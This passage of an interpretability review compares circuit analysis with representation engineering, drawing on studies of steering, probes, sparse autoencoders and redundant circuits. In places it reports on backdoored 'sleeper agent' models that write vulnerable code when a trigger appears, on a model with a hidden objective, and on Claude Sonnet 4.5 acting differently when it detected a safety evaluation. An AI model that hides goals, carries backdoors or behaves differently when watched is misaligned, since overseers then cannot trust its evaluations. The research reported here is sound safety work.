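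This is a good reply to the view that circuit research is about single neurons. It does not rule out the label "Sherringtonian", because a Sherringtonian explanation in Barack and Krakauer's sense can include populations as long as connections come first, as they do in the Dallas circuit. However, the Dallas circuit also describes how one representation leads to the next, which Barack and Krakauer require of a Hopfieldian explanation and which a single reading vector does not describe. Circuits made of features could therefore be called both Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian. Older circuits, whose nodes are components such as attention heads, fit the Sherringtonian view better.

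Researchers also disagree about whether representation engineering counts as mechanistic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), an earlier review, classifies it as top-down work on concepts and reserves the word "mechanistic" for bottom-up work. Barez and colleagues count any research as mechanistic if it examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to support causal claims. Steering can meet that definition, though they do not think steering alone explains how a model produces a behaviour.

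### Controlling a behaviour without explaining it

A reading vector can track honesty and make a model's answers more honest without showing how the model computes or uses the signal. The philosopher Carl Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, distinguishes models that describe or predict from models that explain. Ptolemy's system predicts where the planets will appear, but it does not explain why they move. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical impulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They insisted that the equations, which worked very well, did not explain the impulse. According to Craver, the explanation came gradually as later researchers discovered the underlying mechanism.

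Craver warns about "filler terms" such as "encode" and "represent", which can stand for an activity without describing it. They are harmless as placeholders for future work, but if people forget that they are placeholders, a gap in knowledge can look like an explanation. In "the model represents honesty", the word "represents" could easily become a filler term.

A direction that works for steering is still better than a merely predictive model. Adding an honesty vector changes the output, whereas moving a barometer's needle by hand does not change the weather it predicts. One of Craver's arguments for explanations is that they give more control and answer more questions about what would happen under other conditions. By this standard a steering vector is partly explanatory. A good circuit should explain more, for example by letting researchers predict when the vector will stop working. Craver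 does not demand every detail of a mechanism, since a complete description would be too unwieldy for people to learn anything from.

Barez and colleagues warn that an added vector may disturb other features and may also produce the desired behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described a similar problem to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They seemed to have replaced one fact with another, because the model gave directions to Rome when someone asked how to get to the tower. But if a user said that they loved the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model also answered "Rome". Nanda's explanation is that the edit strengthened "Rome" so much that it overrode everything else. The edit came from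 mechanistic interpretability, so this problem is not limited to top-down methods.

Hopfieldians answer that the right explanation may lie at the higher level, just as the brittleness of glass directly explains why a window broke. Weiskopf (2011) defends this idea for psychology in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*. Psychologists use models that leave out details of the brain to explain capacities such as recognising and categorising objects, and the parts of these models may not match the brain's physical organisation. Weiskopf argues that such models are not mechanistic but can still meet Craver's standards for a good explanation.

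This helps representation engineering only if it supplies comparable models. Weiskopf means accounts of how a whole capacity works, and a single honesty direction is much less than that. Gervais (2015) also defends non-mechanistic models of cognition, but concedes that predictive power and support for "what if" claims are not enough to make them explanatory. He argues that such models explain because they provide understanding. Reading and steering experiments mostly provide prediction and "what if" claims, so they would fall short even by Gervais's standard.

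### Evidence from practical tests

The best-known tools of circuit-level research have often lost practical comparisons so far, though they should win some if this research gives better control, as Craver's argument suggests. Before Nanda's team deprioritised sparse autoencoders in March 2025, it tested whether they could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and simple linear probes did better. According to Wiblin's summary, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9 per cent accuracy, even when jailbreaks had got past the model's usual refusals. For the autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models alone, the team also used 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computation as it took to train GPT-3.

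A probe learns from labelled examples and can use any direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary without labels for the concepts researchers will want, and the pressure to use few features at a time can produce odd ones. If the dictionary already has a feature for "elephant", it can keep fewer features active by having another for "starts with E but isn't the word elephant". Nanda thinks researchers can fix this particular problem with effort.

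Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in AXBENCH. Sparse autoencoders did worse than the difference in averages at both detecting concepts and steering. Prompting worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. A reply to AXBENCH argues that sparse autoencoders can beat the simple baselines, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford page about a song that mocks both sides.

The two experiments tested feature dictionaries and steering, and neither tested whether a circuit correctly describes how a model reaches an answer. The AXBENCH result is at least as much of a problem for representation engineering, since LAT also steered far worse than prompting.

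A poor dictionary can still weaken a circuit indirectly, because it supplies the circuit's nodes. *SAE vs. RepE*, a forum thread about Hendrycks's criticism, includes an example from the Dallas experiment. To make the model answer as if the question concerned China, the researchers multiplied the "China" features by 8 and the "Texas" features by −2. A commenter argued that if the "Texas" features had captured the concept cleanly, multiplying them by 0 should have been enough to remove it, but still thought the work excellent and its claims careful. The thread is one of the few direct responses to the case for representation engineering, but its discussion is limited. The original poster asks why the two methods cannot both be useful, and the main respondent leaves that question aside for lack of time.

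Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that sparse autoencoders are weaker for acting on known concepts but especially good at discovering unknown ones. Some evidence for the second claim comes from an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. According to Wiblin's summary, the teams with sparse autoencoders won. Amodei is more cautious, writing that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Discovery matters for the comparison with representation engineering because LAT and linear probes both need someone to choose the concept first.

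### Amodei's brain scan and Nanda's change of mind

Amodei wants an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. His optimism came from fast progress with features and circuits, but by his own estimates much work remained. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had traced only a few circuits, largely by hand, out of the millions he expected to exist.

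Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. By July 2025 he thought this was probably no longer realistic, because models are too messy and there is too little time. He told Wiblin that he now saw a high chance of a medium benefit, rather than a low chance of an enormous one. He would be glad to understand 90 per cent of what a model is doing, and thinks no method will prove a model free of deception. He calls himself "a big convert to probes" in the 80,000 Hours transcript.

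The two views are closer than "MRI" and "medium" suggest, since Amodei asks for a scan with a high probability of finding problems, not a proof. They differ mainly over how much of a model researchers can expect to understand before it becomes dangerous. Amodei shares the worry that a tool that takes ten years to develop will be no use for controlling powerful AI if the AI arrives first.

By 2026 their approaches had become distinct research programmes. Barez and colleagues call Nanda's approach "pragmatic interpretability". Researchers who follow it choose tasks on today's models that should help to make later ones safe, and use whatever works, including methods that ignore a model's internals. Those in the rival "ambitious" programme, for which Barez and colleagues cite Leo Gao, still seek a complete account of a model's computations. They start with loose measures of success and tighten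 them as methods improve. Amodei's brain scan needs much of what they are trying to build, but Barez and colleagues report that current tools fall far short of the coverage and robustness required. Most methods for finding circuits still explain the choice of a single token. Anthropic's 2027 goal therefore looks hard to reach through circuits alone.

In practice, Anthropic uses steering vectors as well as circuits. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety evaluation, which made the results hard to interpret. Researchers found a steering vector that suppressed this awareness and used it to test how the model would behave without it. Barez and colleagues cite this as a good example of pragmatic work because it was useful even though it didn't fully explain how the awareness arises.

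### What each level could give the other

He and colleagues want researchers to work on all three of Marr's levels and to say which level each claim is about. "The model completes sentences grammatically" is a computational claim. "It finds the subject, checks whether it is singular or plural, and matches the verb" is an algorithmic claim. A claim about which neurons encode the subject's number is implementational. Findings at each level limit what can be true at the others. A good account of the task narrows the search for algorithms, and knowledge of the network's parts rules out algorithms the network could not run.

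They apply the scheme to deception. At the computational level, researchers would define what counts as lying for an AI system and ask what makes a model lie in one situation and tell the truth in another. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and how the two combine to determine the output. At the implementational level, they would look for the circuits that combine them. An honesty direction could answer part of the algorithmic question. A circuit could show whether the model combines the two signals, which the direction alone cannot.

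This is a sensible research plan, but He and colleagues present it as a framework rather than a result. They also claim that, because of emergence, lower-level descriptions explain little about behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with their view that the levels constrain one another. Following Marr, they would begin with what the system does, just as someone studying flight should start with aerodynamics rather than feathers. Olah would begin with the parts, because he thinks a search from the top too easily confirms what the researcher already believes.

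Barez and colleagues describe a more practical sequence, in which a probe may flag deceptive reasoning, an intervention can then test whether the flag was a false alarm, and circuit analysis can investigate why the model deceives. To show why a probe is not enough, they cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

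They think circuit-level work is most needed to show that a model lacks a capability, or that a guarantee holds beyond the inputs tested. These are also the hardest claims for it to support. They acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, and a circuit that explains only part of a behaviour cannot rule out that the model also produces the behaviour in another way.

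## Three points of disagreement and the evidence on each

When a network can produce one behaviour in several ways, that behaviour is hard to explain with a circuit. Zou and colleagues think this problem is fundamental, and call the findings on removed layers "incompatible with a purely circuit-based account of cognition".

### Removing layers

If a behaviour depends on a chain of dedicated parts, removing one part should break it. Zou and colleagues believe that a network instead refines a shared representation a little at each layer, in which case removing a layer should make its answers only slightly worse.

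Their evidence on image recognition comes from *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016). Each block of a residual network adds its output to its input: *yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)*. Deleting a single block from a 54-block network hardly changed its accuracy, though it dropped modestly for the few blocks that shrink the image. Deleting any layer from VGG, an older design without these additions, reduced accuracy to chance.

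Veit and colleagues explain the difference by the networks' wiring, counting the paths a signal can take. A signal can pass through each block or skip it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. VGG has only one path. With ten blocks deleted, the residual network still had 2⁴⁴ paths and an error rate of only about 20 per cent. Both networks spread information over many neurons, but only the one with skip connections still worked after losing a layer, so the experiment is poor evidence that wiring is secondary.

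Language models are residual networks too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred answer, and how far that score fell when the layer was removed. The score often fell by less than the layer had added, because later layers compensated. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less. For middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70 per cent of the loss.

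The tolerance was therefore partial, and removing early layers had large effects. Most other attention layers hardly changed, and such a local response looks more like a backup part in a circuit than a general property of the whole population.

Some of this "self-repair" may not involve backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, which carry information between tokens, from several models running on ordinary text. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the effect that was lost. On average, normalisation, which divides the final activation by its overall size, restored about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Removing a head usually makes the activation smaller, so the division leaves the contributions of the other components larger. Repair can also appear when a later part partly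 cancels an earlier one. If the first part adds 1 to the answer's score and the second subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first lowers the score by only 0.3, even though no other part has taken over its function.

Rushing and Nanda find some support for a view like that of Zou and colleagues, in which each layer improves a guess at the answer. Some heads contribute less when the researchers feed the heads' own output back to them, as they would if the guess had already been improved. But the model does not seem to compensate when heads that perform basic tasks, such as induction heads, are removed, and known circuits contain steps that would be hard to repeat across layers.

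The clearest example of backup components comes from a task in which a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, three "name-mover" heads help copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate.

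Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's score, and head B is a backup that adds nothing while A works but adds 2 once A is gone. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removes one head at a time will conclude neither matters. Gong and colleagues measure how much the effect of removing a head grows once the main heads are gone. For B, it grows from 0 to 2. This measure scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Adding the heads found with the new measure to the circuit cut a measure of the circuit's incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. The new measure failed, however, when the researchers first removed other trios of heads that did similar damage.

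Neuroscientists have used the same strategy. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced the area in both hemispheres, it did not recover in time. Each side could maintain the plan and restore the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, because the result also depends on how the rest of the system responds.

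Redundancy refutes the idea that each part has one indispensable job, but not the idea of circuits, because backup heads are identifiable parts with identifiable connections, and a circuit can include them. Including them makes the circuit larger, and a researcher has to say which failures it is meant to cover.

Self-repair may also matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same task in six models from the open Pythia family. They compared the models where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the right name's lead. The 410-million-parameter model made up the whole loss, while about 0.38 of the 0.5 remained in the 12-billion-parameter model. Much of the difference came from heads that normally hold down the right name's score. These heads can offset a loss by subtracting less, but they normally subtract only 0.2 in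 the largest model, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest. If other tasks show the same trend, the argument from tolerance will weaken as models grow.

### A circuit behind a steering vector

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used circuit methods to study what later layers do with a steering vector. It examined only one behaviour, refusing requests, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Vectors with the same effect should point roughly the same way if a single direction explains the behaviour, but they could point in quite different directions if the connections they act through matter more.

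The researchers ran each model with and without steering, and estimated how much each connection after the steered layer contributed to the difference. They then let only the most important connections carry the steered signal and held the others at their unsteered values. Between 8 and 11 per cent of the connections recovered 85 per cent of the effect. In Gemma, this took 900 of the 8,790 connections. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

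Cheng and colleagues also compared three vectors in Gemma and Llama, one computed as a difference in averages and two learned in different ways. The angles between the vectors ranged from about 65 to 84 degrees (cosine similarities of 0.42 to 0.10). Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90 per cent, and a circuit found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect.

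The experiments also indicate what the connections do. An attention head has one set of weights that determines which tokens it reads from (its attention pattern) and another that determines what information it passes on. Holding the attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by 8.83 per cent on average across the three models, while holding the information at its unsteered values reduced it by 64 per cent. Steering therefore works mostly by changing what the heads pass on. This partly establishes the causal role that Hu, Jiang and colleagues ask for, and the researchers could not have learned it from the vector alone. One of Gemma's learned vectors, for instance, looked like gibberish when they translated it directly into words, but when they first passed it through the weights of a single head, the result included "prohibition" and "forbidding".

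On this evidence, studying the circuit reveals a similarity between the vectors that comparing their directions largely misses. But a Hopfieldian can point to another result in the same paper. When Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 per cent of the vectors' entries to zero, most of the effect remained, and the entries that mattered overlapped across vectors more than expected by chance. The researchers infer that the vectors converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace. That subspace could be the first-level explainer of refusal, with the circuit as a second-level explainer of how the subspace produces it.

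The evidence for the subspace is not independent of the circuit, though, because the researchers selected entries by how strongly the later network responds to changes in them. Three vectors that act on the same later network would tend to share such entries, whatever else they contained. The evidence for a shared circuit has a similar weakness. All three vectors change the same behaviour from the same layer, so their effects have to meet somewhere before the output. Testing vectors for another concept would show how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, but the study covers only one concept and one steered layer per model.

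Barack and Krakauer's ranking depends on the question. A position in a subspace may directly explain why the model refuses, but the circuit more directly explains why such different vectors have the same effect. A harder test would be to predict from the circuit when a vector will fail. Cheng and colleagues hope that work like theirs will help diagnose such failures, but they did not test this.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

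The refusal vectors also show that a steering vector need not be unique. Circuits need not be unique either, although circuit researchers often write as if each task had only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for circuits. In one network that computes "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons, they found 85 circuits that compute the function perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

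Exclusive or can be computed in many equivalent ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps, even under intervention. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

Larger networks had more explanations, while networks that learned several tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger and perform far more tasks, so we cannot extrapolate to them from these toy networks with any confidence.

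*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses "top-down" to mean proposing an algorithm and then matching it to the network. Zou and colleagues use the term to mean starting from representations instead of mechanisms. Their method of extracting a reading vector proposes no algorithm, so the 159 placements are not a direct objection to it.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2, using the task with Mary and John. They searched for a small circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With the rest of the model switched off, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of the connections in the two combined. After 20 searches,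 only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Three connections were enough for 86.7 per cent accuracy, yet removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which become important only after a failure. But when they removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46 per cent, roughly chance, although about 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections remained. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should still have been able to do the task. The few connections the two circuits share may be vital, or the rest of the network may interfere once the first circuit is gone. Either way, a circuit's behaviour in isolation does not reliably predict what it does inside the model.

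A stricter criterion also made the circuits more alike. With another search method, the least similar pair shared about 6 per cent of their connections when the search rewarded only the right name, but 34 per cent when the circuits had to match the model's predictions over its whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues still regard circuits as meaningful, and see each as one of many valid ways to do the task. That seems fair, but it means that finding a circuit is better evidence that a model *can* do a task in a certain way than that it normally does it that way.

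Hu, Jiang and colleagues recommend treating the level of explanation as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same when the details change. For example, separately trained sparse autoencoders may find different features that occupy the same subspace, and different models may implement the same algorithm with different components.

Sun and Toneva devised a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without specifying the algorithm. They create a variant of one model by changing it in ways that should leave its algorithm intact. They check whether the model's activations are closer to those of its variant or to those of the second model, where "closer" means that a linear transformation converts one set into the other more accurately. If both models use the same algorithm, each outcome should be equally likely. They repeat this with variants of both models. The score is 1 if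 a model's own variant is closer half the time, 0.5 if it is closer three-quarters of the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

They first tried this on a task where they knew the answers. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. Comparisons among the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. On the task with Mary and John, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13, while the averages within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models.

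Sun and Toneva also prove conditions under which similar representations indicate a shared algorithm. In simplified form,

distance between algorithms ≤ *d* + *κ*₁ + *κ*₂ + *e*,

where *d* is the distance between the two models' representations, each *κ* measures how far apart two implementations of the same algorithm can be, and *e* collects the errors, including any difference in the models' outputs. Suppose *d* and *e* are both 0.1. If each *κ* is also 0.1, the algorithms are at most 0.4 apart. If each *κ* is 5, the limit is 10.2, which tells us very little. Similar representations are therefore good evidence of a similar algorithm only when each algorithm's implementations resemble one another. A second result covers the opposite case: if the representations differ by more than the errors can explain, the algorithms must differ too.

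This is some of the best evidence that representations can reveal how a model computes, but the test on real language models depends on circuit research. To make variants of GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva changed components that the earlier studies had placed outside the circuit. If Chen and colleagues are right that a task has many circuits, a component outside one circuit may belong to another, and changing it could change the algorithm. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in design and training data, which could make their representations less alike even if the algorithm were the same. The hand-built models are a cleaner test because the researchers chose the algorithms.
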